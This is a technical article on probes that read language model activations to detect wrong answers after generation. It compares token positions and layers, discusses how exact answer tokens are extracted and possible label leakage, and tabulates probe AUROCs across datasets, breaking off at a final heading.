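# Token position and layer choice in probes that detect language model errors after generation

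## How an error probe reads a language model's activations

A post-generation error probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a language model's answer is wrong. Its input is the model's activations, which are vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes the answer it has written. The probe doesn't use a search engine or a second model. Because it needs access to the activations, outsiders can use one only on models with published weights, but developers can also use one on their own closed models.

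A model computes hundreds or thousands of activation vectors for a single answer, and a probe usually uses just one. How well the probe detects errors depends on which vector it uses, so this choice also affects any comparison with simpler detection methods.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. A stack of layers then revises that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each layer as a block with two parts. An attention part brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network (the MLP) then works on each token separately. Both parts take their input from a running total, the residual stream, and add their output back into it. Writing e(t) for the embedding of token t,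 and a(i,t) and m(i,t) for what the attention part and the MLP of layer i add, the total after layer l is

h(l,t) = e(t) + [a(1,t) + m(1,t)] + … + [a(l,t) + m(l,t)].

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score (a logit) for every possible next token. What one layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. A signal that is easy to read at a middle layer can therefore be harder to read at the last layer, and several studies get their best probes from intermediate layers.

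"Layer 16" can refer to different activations in different papers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) numbers the layers from 0, the embedding, to L, the final block. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, use the output of the MLP instead of the running total. They tried both in preliminary experiments, along with the attention heads, and found no significant difference.

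Information passes from one token to another only through attention, and in the models discussed here it passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, lets each position in the text-generating half of the network attend only to itself and earlier positions. It does this by setting the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. GPT, Llama and Qwen models keep only that half of the network, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. So h(l,t) can depend only on tokens 1 to t.

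In an example from Orgad and colleagues, a response begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The activation at "is" may strongly favour "Hartford", since the model uses it to pick the next word, but the model has not yet picked that word. The activation at "Hartford" includes the chosen word. The activation at "city" may still carry something about "Hartford" if an attention head has copied it there. No head is guaranteed to do this, so the choice of token matters.

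Because attention is one-way, later words never change earlier activations. A researcher can therefore run the finished question and answer through the model once and collect the vectors for every token and layer.

### Building a probe

Orgad and colleagues started with questions whose answers are known, drawn from ten datasets that included the trivia collection TriviaQA. They used 10,000 questions for training and another 10,000 for testing from each dataset that was large enough. Their arithmetic set had about 2,000 for training and 650 for testing. They put the questions to four models from the Mistral and Llama families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They let the models answer at any length, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

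Each answer then needs a label. For most datasets, the researchers used a simple text match that counted an answer as correct if the known answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. On one dataset this rule marked correct answers as wrong, so they had a language model grade the answers there. They left out refusals. Different models get different questions wrong, so building a probe for another model requires generating and labeling that model's answers.

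Next comes storage of h(l,t) for the chosen layer and token, and then the fitting of the probe itself:

p(wrong) = sigmoid(w · h(l,t) + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a single constant. The dot product w · h(l,t) measures how far the activation lies along one particular direction in the model's internal space, and the sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A total of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88, and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. With y = 1 for a wrong answer and y = 0 for a correct one, fitting means finding the w and b that minimise the sum of

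−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over the training answers, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. This is ordinary logistic regression. The language model stays exactly as it was. (Orgad and colleagues use 1 for correct, which reverses the signs of w and b and changes nothing else.)

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of error detectors, rescales the activations before probing, and its probe joins the vectors from two tokens into one long input. If nobody specifies a layer, its code uses the highest-numbered layer in storage, which is not necessarily a good choice.

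A separate probe can be built for each combination of layer and token, so a model with L layers and a response of T tokens give L × T possible probes. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each activation. A 50-token response therefore produces 32 × 50 = 1,600 vectors, or about 6.5 million numbers. Because token 17 may be the answer in one response and a comma in the next, a usable probe needs a rule that picks the token afresh for each response, such as "the last generated token", "the last token of the prompt" or "the exact answer token", meaning the token whose change would alter whether the answer is correct.

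With so many combinations of layer and token position to try, some will score well by luck, so researchers choose among them using a validation set. Orgad and colleagues set aside a fifth of their training data, used it to pick the best layer for each token position, and only then turned to the test questions. Picking the layer on the test questions would overstate how well the probe works on new ones.

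Fresh questions also matter because classifiers with thousands of inputs memorise their training data. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, checked for this by randomly shuffling their true and false labels and training again. Their classifier, a small neural network, still reached 62.5% training accuracy on the shuffled labels, compared with 86.4% on the real ones. They took this as evidence that it could not completely overfit. That is reasonable, but the classifier had evidently memorised some of the labels, and training accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

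A trained probe cannot be transferred from one model to another. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the activations of one model, the reading model, to check text that other models wrote. Each probe is specific to one reading model, layer and numerical precision. Switching to a new reading model requires extracting all the activations again, which takes under an hour on one A100 processor, and repeating the layer search if the architecture is unfamiliar.

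### Scoring a probe with AUROC

Most papers in this literature report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen correct one.

Suppose a probe scores five answers. The two wrong ones get 0.90 and 0.40, and the three correct ones get 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Pairing each wrong answer with each correct one gives six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.90 outranks all three correct answers, and the one at 0.40 outranks two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

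AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the probe halved all five scores, the AUROC would still be 0.83, even though the probabilities would mean something quite different. A probe with a good AUROC can also make poor decisions at a fixed cutoff. If a user flags every answer that scores above 0.5 in the example, the probe catches one wrong answer, misses the other and raises one false alarm, so three of the five decisions are right. On 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for the last layer had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 62% with the cutoff at 0.5. When they used 30% of the sentences to find a better cutoff, accuracy on the others rose to 71%.

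A detector can score above chance without measuring whether a response is correct. In *Grounding Probes*, ranking responses by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664. A probe that scores 0.66 on similar data may be detecting little more than a difference in length between wrong and correct answers.

### Reading before the answer and after it

A probe can read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the question but before it has written anything, or at a token in the finished response. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) labels its two settings TBG, for "to be generated", and SLT, for "second-last token". Other papers use the same abbreviations.

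A probe that reads activations at the end of the prompt can estimate how often the model will get a question wrong, but it can't tell which answers are wrong. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so these activations depend only on the prompt. Suppose the model answers one question thirty times with random sampling and gets it right twenty times. The probe must give all thirty answers the same score, at best an estimate of the one-third error rate, so its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. A probe that reads the response has input that varies between answers, so it might be able to tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

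Orgad and colleagues call the end-of-question reading "inherently inaccurate" on these grounds. The objection is strongest when answers are sampled at random. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the answer, so the information about whether it will be wrong is in some sense present before the first word is generated. An end-of-question probe can then score well above chance, perhaps just by detecting hard questions. This makes it a useful control, because a probe on the finished answer that does no better has gained nothing from the answer.

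### The rival methods

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked to judge its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the version that most later papers copy in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The prompt repeats the question, gives the proposed answer and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability of option (A), so a low value signals an error. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores tended to be near 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) and had less effect on AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped on short-answer tasks.

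Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its output, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". Using it requires no access to probabilities or activations, so it is the only option for many users of commercial systems. Models tend to state round numbers. If the scale runs from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, there are only eleven possible scores, so many pairs of answers will tie.

Token-probability baselines use the probabilities, or the raw logits, that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A researcher must reduce these to one number per answer, commonly the mean or the minimum. The minimum picks out the least certain token, whereas the mean can hide one low-probability name among a dozen high-probability words. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) lists two other usual summaries: perplexity, which comes from the average log-probability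 of the tokens, and length-normalised entropy, which averages the model's uncertainty over each next token. Multiplying all the probabilities together works badly. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 1,800 times that of "Kevin Durant is a basketball player". The false sentence is shorter and probably appears often in the training data.

Sampling methods generate several answers to the same question, with some randomness, and measure how much they agree. In self-consistency, the score is the share of samples that give the same answer. If the model answers Hartford in seven of ten samples, New Haven in two and Bridgeport in one, Hartford has a self-consistency of 0.7. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, so that "Hartford" and "It's Hartford" are in the same group, and then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log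 p. Here that is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80, while ten identical answers would give 0. Both methods require ten generations here instead of one, and neither can detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

Despite its name, the "Semantic Entropy Probe" in *OpenHalDet* is an error probe in the sense used here. Its training labels are "correct" and "hallucination", and it draws no repeated samples when it scores an answer.

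### Where early probes looked

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They added a small output unit and read it at the last token of the question, before the model generated an answer. For training, they sampled thirty answers to each question, so a question with twenty correct samples appeared in the data twenty times as "I know" and ten times as "I don't know". They finetuned the entire language model along with the new unit, so this was not strictly a probe. After training on trivia, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a task of completing passages.

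A year later, Azaria and Mitchell read a language model's activations at the final word of a finished statement, without changing the model. They wrote most of their 6,084 true and false statements from tables of facts, for example "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They trained a separate classifier on each of five of the model's 32 layers. On topics absent from its training data, the best classifier averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2.

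In many of those statements, the last word determines whether the statement is true, so replacing "Aruba" makes the sentence false. Reading the final token made sense for such text. It also did little harm in the many later studies that, according to Orgad and colleagues, used example prompts to keep answers short or allowed only a single token. But chat models usually continue past the answer. They add a clause about the iconic city or begin to repeat themselves, and the last token may be a full stop far from "Hartford". In 2024, Orgad and colleagues let responses run on and probed the answer token itself. By 2026, some researchers were choosing the token as well as the layer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that activations at the final token were "frequently corrupted" by drift and repetition, and read the end of the first sentence instead.

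## What counts as the exact answer token and how it is found

To probe the token that states the answer, a researcher has to find that token in thousands of responses, many of them wrong. This requires a definition of the token and a procedure for finding it, and the choice of procedure can change how accurate the probe appears to be.

### Two definitions

Orgad and colleagues (ICLR 2025) define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring anything the model writes afterwards. In the Connecticut example, "Hartford" qualifies and "iconic" does not.

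The definition has to be read loosely when the answer is already wrong. If a response names New Haven as the capital of Connecticut, changing it to Bridgeport leaves the answer wrong, and only Hartford would fix it. So "would change" has to mean "could change, given the right replacement". Taken literally, the definition also covers too many tokens. Changing "is" to "isn't" makes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" false, but nobody would call "is" the answer. These problems do little harm in practice, because Orgad and colleagues use the definition to check by hand that their automatic extraction works, not to locate the tokens.

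Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, instead define exact answer tokens by the meaning of the sentence, using semantic frame theory, which describes a situation by its participants and their roles. Core elements define the situation, and non-core elements add context. The exact answer tokens are the core elements that supply what the question asks for. In one example, a response names Columbia as the capital of South Carolina and then describes the city as a hub for government and culture. Only "Columbia" is an exact answer token. They also mark exact question tokens, here "South Carolina" and "capital", for experiments on where the error signal comes from.

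For a simple answer, both definitions pick the same word. The frame definition is easier to apply to wrong answers, because a wrong answer fills the same role as a right one. If someone asks who invented the telephone and the model says Thomas Edison, a reader can identify "Thomas Edison" as the exact answer without knowing that the correct answer is Alexander Graham Bell.

### Hard cases

A name often spans several tokens, but a probe usually reads only one. At "Thomas", the model has not yet generated "Edison" and could still name Thomas Watson, Bell's assistant. Orgad and colleagues therefore probe the first and last tokens of the answer separately, along with the tokens just before and after it. Their main results use the last token of the answer, which did better than the first.

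The last token isn't always the one that makes a name wrong. If the right answer is George W. Bush and the model writes "George H. W. Bush", the mistake is in the middle. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) gives the example "born in 2002", in which only "02" may be wrong. The probe in that study scores every token, but its training labels cover whole spans and don't mark which token is wrong. Part of the training loss therefore depends on the highest score in each span. That part is low for a wrong span if at least one token scores high, and for a supported span only if every token scores low.

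The exact answer tokens show where a response states its answer, but the error may have started earlier. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked for the birth date of the American who wrote a series of four vampire romances. It answered, "Anne Rice was born on October 4, 1941." That sentence is true, but the question describes the Twilight books, whose author, Stephenie Meyer, was born on December 24, 1973. The exact answer is the date, since the question asks for it, but the model apparently went wrong several tokens earlier, when it picked the writer.

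A model can also reverse its answer within a response. In another example from the same paper, the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The Llama model begins with "No", describes both men as American, and correctly concludes that the answer is yes. Under the definition from Orgad and colleagues, the exact answer is the opening "No", because the definition disregards everything after it. Their labeling rule is consistent with this, since it counts a response as correct only if the right answer comes before any wrong one. The frame definition doesn't determine which answer to choose, because "No" and "yes" fill the same role.

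If the label and the answer token are chosen by different rules, the probe can train on a wrong answer labeled "correct". For example, if a response says "No" but ends with "yes", a judge that reads the whole response might accept the final "yes" and label the response correct, while the probe reads the activation at "No".

Lists are harder still. Suppose a model is asked for the capitals of the three Baltic states and answers "Minsk, Tallinn and Riga". The response is wrong because Minsk should be Vilnius, but the last token of the answer belongs to Riga, which is correct. A probe that reads this token can detect the error only if attention has carried some information about it forward from "Minsk". A single label for the response also doesn't identify which city is wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* labels individual entities, so each city would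 get its own label.

A response may give the right answer and then add something false, such as "Hartford, the largest city in the state", when Bridgeport is larger. "Hartford" is the exact answer under either definition, and the label is "correct". This follows an old convention. The *Assessor Instructions* from NIST, the US standards institute, tell people judging question-answering systems to accept an answer that comes with "miscellaneous other stuff", but say they should probably reject it if the other text makes the answer hard to recognise. A probe trained on such labels estimates whether the stated answer is wrong. It may miss false statements elsewhere in the response, which it was not trained to find.

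### How researchers extract the tokens

Orgad and colleagues use simple rules when a question has a fixed set of possible answers, such as the three valid labels in their dataset on logical inference between sentences. But when they asked models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the models didn't keep to the allowed labels, and the researchers sometimes couldn't tell even by hand whether an answer was correct. They fixed this by adding a worked example to the prompt. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) cites recent studies that question how reliable scoring is for multiple-choice tests, despite their reputation for being easy to score.

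For open questions, the researchers first search the response for the known correct answer. If they find it, that text becomes the exact answer. Otherwise, they give the question and the response to Mistral-7b-Instruct, along with a few worked examples, and ask it to copy out the short answer or write "NO ANSWER". They use this model even when a Llama model wrote the response. A program then checks that the extracted text occurs in the response. If it doesn't, they repeat the extraction, making up to five attempts in all. They drop any response that yields no valid answer.

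A text search then finds the tokens that make up the extracted answer. This is straightforward unless the model repeats itself. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, the Llama model is asked which corner of Missouri is home to a certain radio station, and it mentions the Ozark Mountains three times before reaching its length limit. Only one mention can be used, and the first fits the definition best because the definition excludes later text.

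Orgad and colleagues also tried a simpler method on 1,000 TriviaQA samples, having each model extract the answers from its own responses. The success rate was 0.99 for both base models, 0.96 for Mistral-7b-Instruct and 0.95 for Llama3-8b-Instruct. It's unclear whether success means that a person would have picked the same words, or only that the model returned some valid piece of the response. The second standard is much easier to meet, since "an iconic city" would pass.

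Luo and colleagues take the first reading and cite this result as accuracy above 95%. In their own study, they give GPT-4o the question and the response, but not the correct answer, and prompt it to extract the short answer whether or not it is right. One of the prompt's worked examples gives "Thomas Edison" as the extracted answer for who invented the telephone. They also allow five attempts and drop the failures. When they checked by hand, GPT-4o had identified the exact answer tokens correctly in 96.62% of cases. At that rate, a test set of 2,000 responses, the size they use for each dataset, would have about 68 answers located incorrectly. That is few enough for most purposes, but the 96.62% combines right and wrong answers, and GPT-4o could be worse at extracting one than the other.

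### Does finding the token require the correct answer?

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* describes the exact answer token as the one that matches the ground-truth answer, and objects that locating it is a "chicken-and-egg problem". A user who already had the correct answer could compare it with the response and would not need a probe.

The method could not work if it found the exact answer token only by matching the correct answer, even in experiments where that answer is known. A wrong response usually contains no matching token, so there would be nothing to probe in most of the errors the method is meant to detect.

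The description fits only the first step for open questions, which searches for the known answer. The second step uses only the question and the response, and Luo and colleagues apply that kind of extraction to every response.

A user can find the exact answer token without knowing the correct answer. Orgad and colleagues say that a language model could extract every answer, whether or not it is correct. In their experiments, they located many of the correct answers by searching for the reference answer, which a user wouldn't have, and they say they did this for efficiency. Their AUROC figures therefore don't directly measure how well the probe would work in use.

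Another of the paper's objections is that an extra language model requires more compute. A model can extract its own answers instead, but it still has to process the question and response again and generate a few words. This takes about as much compute as P(True), which also needs an additional pass, and much less than generating ten more answers. Orgad and colleagues suggest training a smaller system just for extraction. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a similar approach with two probes. One predicts whether a token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, which marks out the names and other entities in a text, and the other predicts whether each entity is a hallucination. However, the first probe finds entities in general, and a response may contain several that aren't the answer.

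### How extraction could give away the label

In the mixed procedure, a text search finds most of the correct answers to open questions, and a language model finds most of the wrong ones. If the two methods mark the ends of answers differently, the probe could learn to recognise which method was used. This is another possible flaw, but it is inferred from the published procedure and would need an experiment to confirm.

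Suppose one response says that the capital of Connecticut is "Hartford, an iconic city" and another says that it is "New Haven, a coastal city". The search for the known answer marks only "Hartford". The extractor might return "New Haven, a coastal city", which passes the check because those words occur in the response. The probe would then read "Hartford" in the correct response and "city" in the wrong one. With enough cases like this, it could score well by separating place names from common nouns.

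Language models often disagree with human annotators about where a span ends. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for marking hallucinated passages, the spans that a model marked too broadly were on average 23 words longer than the reference spans, and those it marked too narrowly were on average 31 words shorter. A typical trivia answer is much shorter than these passages and leaves less room for disagreement, so the figures only show that the problem is plausible.

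Some arithmetic gives an idea of how common the problem would have to be. Suppose that a share r of the wrong answers have a telltale ending and none of the correct ones do. A detector that notices only these endings ranks the affected answers perfectly and the others at random, so its AUROC is r + (1 − r) × 0.5. With r = 0.2, that is 0.6. If a probe already has an AUROC of A, and the affected answers are otherwise typical, noticing the endings raises it to

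r + (1 − r) × A.

On TriviaQA with Mistral-7b-Instruct, moving the probe from the last generated token to the exact answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. For the whole gain to come from endings that reveal an answer is wrong, the share of wrong answers with such an ending, r, would have to be (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. That seems unlikely if the extractor is anywhere near 95% accurate, although a weaker cue spread over more answers could have a similar effect.

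Results on closed answer sets also count against this explanation. In the Winobias dataset, each sentence mentions two professions, and the model has to decide which one a pronoun refers to. The same rules can find either profession in the response, whether the answer is right or wrong. The exact answer token still gave the best probe.

A comparison with Luo and colleagues is less conclusive. They extract right and wrong answers with the same procedure, and their ordinary probe on Llama-3-8B reaches an AUROC of 0.776 on TriviaQA and 0.822 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Orgad and colleagues report 0.82 and 0.81 for the same model. If leakage had greatly inflated Orgad and colleagues' scores, we would expect them to be clearly higher than Luo and colleagues' on both datasets. But Luo and colleagues used a different extractor and only 2,000 training examples per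 dataset, compared with Orgad and colleagues' 10,000, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of extraction.

Probably the leakage is small, but testing for it would be easy. A researcher could extract every answer again with a model that never sees the correct one, retrain the probe and compare the scores. An even cheaper check is to train a classifier on nothing but the length of each extracted answer and the type of its last token. If that classifier scores well above 0.5, the probe may be using the same information. (Answer length might also be related to correctness for innocent reasons, so the comparison between extraction methods is the better test.)

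Even a single extractor used throughout could introduce bias. GPT-4o can answer many trivia questions correctly, so despite its instructions, it might handle an answer it detects as wrong a little differently, for instance by adding a qualifying phrase or returning "NO ANSWER" more often.

### What happens to responses without an answer

Dropping responses changes what the test measures. Orgad and colleagues have a good reason to do it: it keeps the probe from learning that a missing answer means a wrong one. But for open questions, a response that contains the known answer automatically passes the first step, so the dropped responses are mostly wrong and likely to be evasive or confused.

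In their extraction prompt, Luo and colleagues include a question about which Swedish actress won an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*. The example response is that no Swedish actress did, although Ingrid Bergman won it. They instruct GPT-4o to write "NO ANSWER" for this response, so one like it would never reach the test set, even though it is a confident factual error that a user would want a detector to catch.

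Excluding responses where extraction fails could raise or lower the AUROC. Suppose a model gives 600 correct and 400 wrong responses, and extraction fails on 40 of the wrong ones. Excluding those 40 lowers the error rate from 40% to 37.5%. That change alone doesn't affect the AUROC, but removing a particular kind of error can. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.85 on the remaining 360 wrong answers, and a fallback method has an AUROC of only 0.60 on the other 40, the AUROC over all 1,000 responses is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.825. If the fallback detects evasive responses easily, the overall AUROC could instead exceed 0.85.

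If every method is scored on the same set of responses, those where the extractor finds an answer, comparisons between methods remain fair. The scores then apply only to those responses, and anyone who uses the probe needs a separate rule for the rest.

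## How probe accuracy changes with token position

Most of the evidence for probing at the exact answer token comes from one experiment, in which Orgad and colleagues trained probes at several positions in the same responses and compared their AUROCs. The exact answer token usually gave the best probe, often by a wide margin. In a few cases it gave almost no improvement, and in one it was clearly worse than a token before the answer.

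### The experiment

The responses could be any length and came from the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The instruct versions had further training to follow instructions.

Of the ten datasets, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies test what a model has memorised. The researchers built Movies from questions about who played a given character in a given film. HotpotQA with context and Natural Questions with context supply Wikipedia text along with the question. Winogrande and Winobias test whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The other three consist of arithmetic word problems (Math), logical inference between sentences (NLI) and film reviews to classify as positive or negative (IMDB).

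The researchers picked the best layer separately for each position, so a position can't score lower than another just because its signal is strongest at a different layer.

Each cell below gives three AUROCs, in this order: last generated token, end of the question, last token of the exact answer.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
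| TriviaQA | 0.83 / 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.71 / 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.77 / 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 / 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.78 / 0.83 |
| Movies | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.85 |
| HotpotQA with context | 0.67 / 0.56 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.63 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.60 / 0.76 |
| Natural Questions with context | 0.78 / 0.70 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.66 / 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.78 |
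| Winobias | 0.65 / 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.80 / 0.93 |
| Winogrande | 0.51 / 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.71 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.65 / 0.78 |
| Math | 0.82 / 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.72 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.72 / 0.95 |
| NLI | 0.77 / 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.79 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.74 / 0.91 |
| IMDB | 0.85 / 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.68 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.87 / 0.96 |

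Probing the exact answer token gives a higher AUROC than probing the last token in 38 of the 40 cells, with an average gain of 0.09 over all 40. It gives a higher AUROC than probing the end of the question in 39 cells, with an average gain of 0.11. On Math with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUROC rises from 0.74 at the last token to 0.92 at the exact answer token.

Surprisingly, the last-token probe scores only about 0.02 higher on average than the end-of-question probe, which can't use anything in the response. The end-of-question probe beats it in 12 of the 40 cells and ties with it in three. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA, the end-of-question probe reaches 0.80 and the last-token probe only 0.72. The results at the exact answer token show that the written answer adds more to what the question reveals than this comparison suggests.

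### The pattern along a response

Orgad and colleagues also measured probe accuracy at every layer across the whole response, from the last token of the question to the last generated token. Accuracy is high immediately after the prompt, which they take to reflect the model's general ability to answer that question. It declines through the response, peaks at the exact answer, and partly recovers toward the end. They found similar patterns in nearly all the datasets and models.

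In the Connecticut example, the words before "Hartford" mostly repeat the question. The activation at "of" helps predict "Connecticut" and probably carries little information about whether the answer will be right. This could explain the dip, though the map alone can't confirm it.

The dip also depends on the probe reading only a single token. A detector that reads the activations from the end of the question through the current token should not get worse as the answer continues, because it still has the earlier activations. *DRIFT* (2026) is consistent with this. Its detector, trained on the question and all the answer tokens, judged partial responses from Qwen2.5-7B to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that requires several steps of reasoning. As the share of answer tokens it could use went from 5% to 100%, its AUROC rose steadily, with no dip in the middle, by a total of 4.9 points (about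 0.05).

Activations from before the answer is stated can also help predict whether it will be correct, at least in a model that reasons at length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. In 412 responses to logic puzzles, the model had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens. For these responses, a probe on the activations up to that point predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens. Only 45 of the 412 responses were wrong, so the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 0.03 to 0.21, and the probe did not outperform every method that used the visible text. Like the detector in *DRIFT*, this probe used many tokens at once, so neither result contradicts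 the dip that Orgad and colleagues found at individual positions.

### Where the answer token gains little

Probing the exact answer token instead of the last token helps least when base models answer questions from memory. On TriviaQA, the probe's score for base Mistral-7B rises from 0.83 to 0.84, barely more than the variation between runs. On Movies, the score falls from 0.79 to 0.78 for base Mistral-7B and from 0.82 to 0.80 for base Llama-3-8B. Across TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, the average gain is under 0.02 for the two base models and about 0.085 for the two instruct models.

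The method helps base models more on some other tasks. The same two models gain 0.24 and 0.32 on Winobias, the largest gains in the table, and 0.14 and 0.13 on Math. Someone who wants to detect factual errors in a base model's answers could reasonably skip finding the answer token, but skipping it would be a bad choice for pronouns or arithmetic.

A probe can improve with a change of token position and still be a poor detector. On Winogrande, probing base Mistral-7B at the exact answer token raises AUC from 0.51, which is close to chance, to 0.69. The probe still ranks nearly a third of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers in the wrong order.

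Probes do clearly better at the end of the question than at the answer only on NLI with base Mistral-7B, where they score 0.88 at the question and 0.84 at the answer. Both figures vary by only about 0.004, so the gap is much too large to be noise. One possible explanation is that the model favours one of the three labels. If it answered "entailment" to nearly everything, whether it was right would depend almost entirely on the question, and a probe could learn to recognise the questions where "entailment" is wrong.

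One token-probability baseline, the mean probability of the answer tokens, has an AUROC of 0.02 on those responses, so reversing its ranking would give 0.98. Some simple property, perhaps which label the model wrote, therefore nearly separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and neither probe makes full use of it. On NLI, probes for the other three models do better at the answer than at the question, by between 0.03 and 0.17. The exception is real, but it probably reflects how one model handled one dataset.

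### Does text after the answer explain the gain?

The gain may arise because models keep writing after they give the answer. If a response stops at "Hartford", the last token is the exact answer token, so the two probes are the same and there is no gain. We might therefore expect longer continuations to produce larger gains.

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* reports that models often state the answer in the first sentence, and that probing at the end of that sentence gives better results than probing at the end of the whole response. This moves the probe closer to the answer without the need to identify which tokens contain it.

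Orgad and colleagues computed their token-probability baselines both over the whole response and over the answer alone, and comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much other text a response contains. For base Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the mean logit gives an AUROC of 0.67 either way, as we'd expect if the responses contained little besides the answer. The probe's gain there is 0.01. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, restricting the mean to the answer raises the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.68, and the probe's gain is 0.14. Llama-3-8B-Instruct doesn't fit this pattern, because the probe gains only 0.02 even though the mean logit's AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.71, which suggests that the responses contain plenty of other text.

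Other figures in the tables suggest that probing just one token past the answer can lower AUROC substantially. On IMDB with base Mistral-7B, the exact answer token and the second-to-last token of the response both have an AUROC of 0.95, with a variation between runs of 0.004. The token after the answer and the last token of the response also match, at 0.85 with a variation of 0.007. The simplest explanation is that nearly every response was a label followed by one more token, perhaps a line break. If so, moving one token past the answer lowered AUROC by 0.10.

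Winobias gives an even starker case. For the same model, the token after the answer matches the second-to-last token, at 0.84 with a variation of 0.012, so the responses seem to end two tokens after the answer. The AUROC falls from 0.89 at the answer to 0.84 one token later and 0.65 at the end. (These are inferences from matching numbers. Anyone with the saved responses could check them in minutes.)

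So the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Which token comes last also matters. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC is 0.81 at the last token and 0.75 at the one before. Treating the second-to-last token as the end of the response would have raised the gain from reading the answer from 0.02 to 0.08.

To test whether probe accuracy depends more on the amount of text after the answer or on the type of token, one could keep the responses fixed and train separate probes at 1, 2, 5 and 20 tokens after the answer. The amount of text would be the main cause if AUROC fell smoothly with distance, while the type of token would matter more if AUROC jumped between words, full stops and end markers. Sorting responses by length would be a poor test, because a model may write more when the question is hard.

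### The first or the last token of the answer

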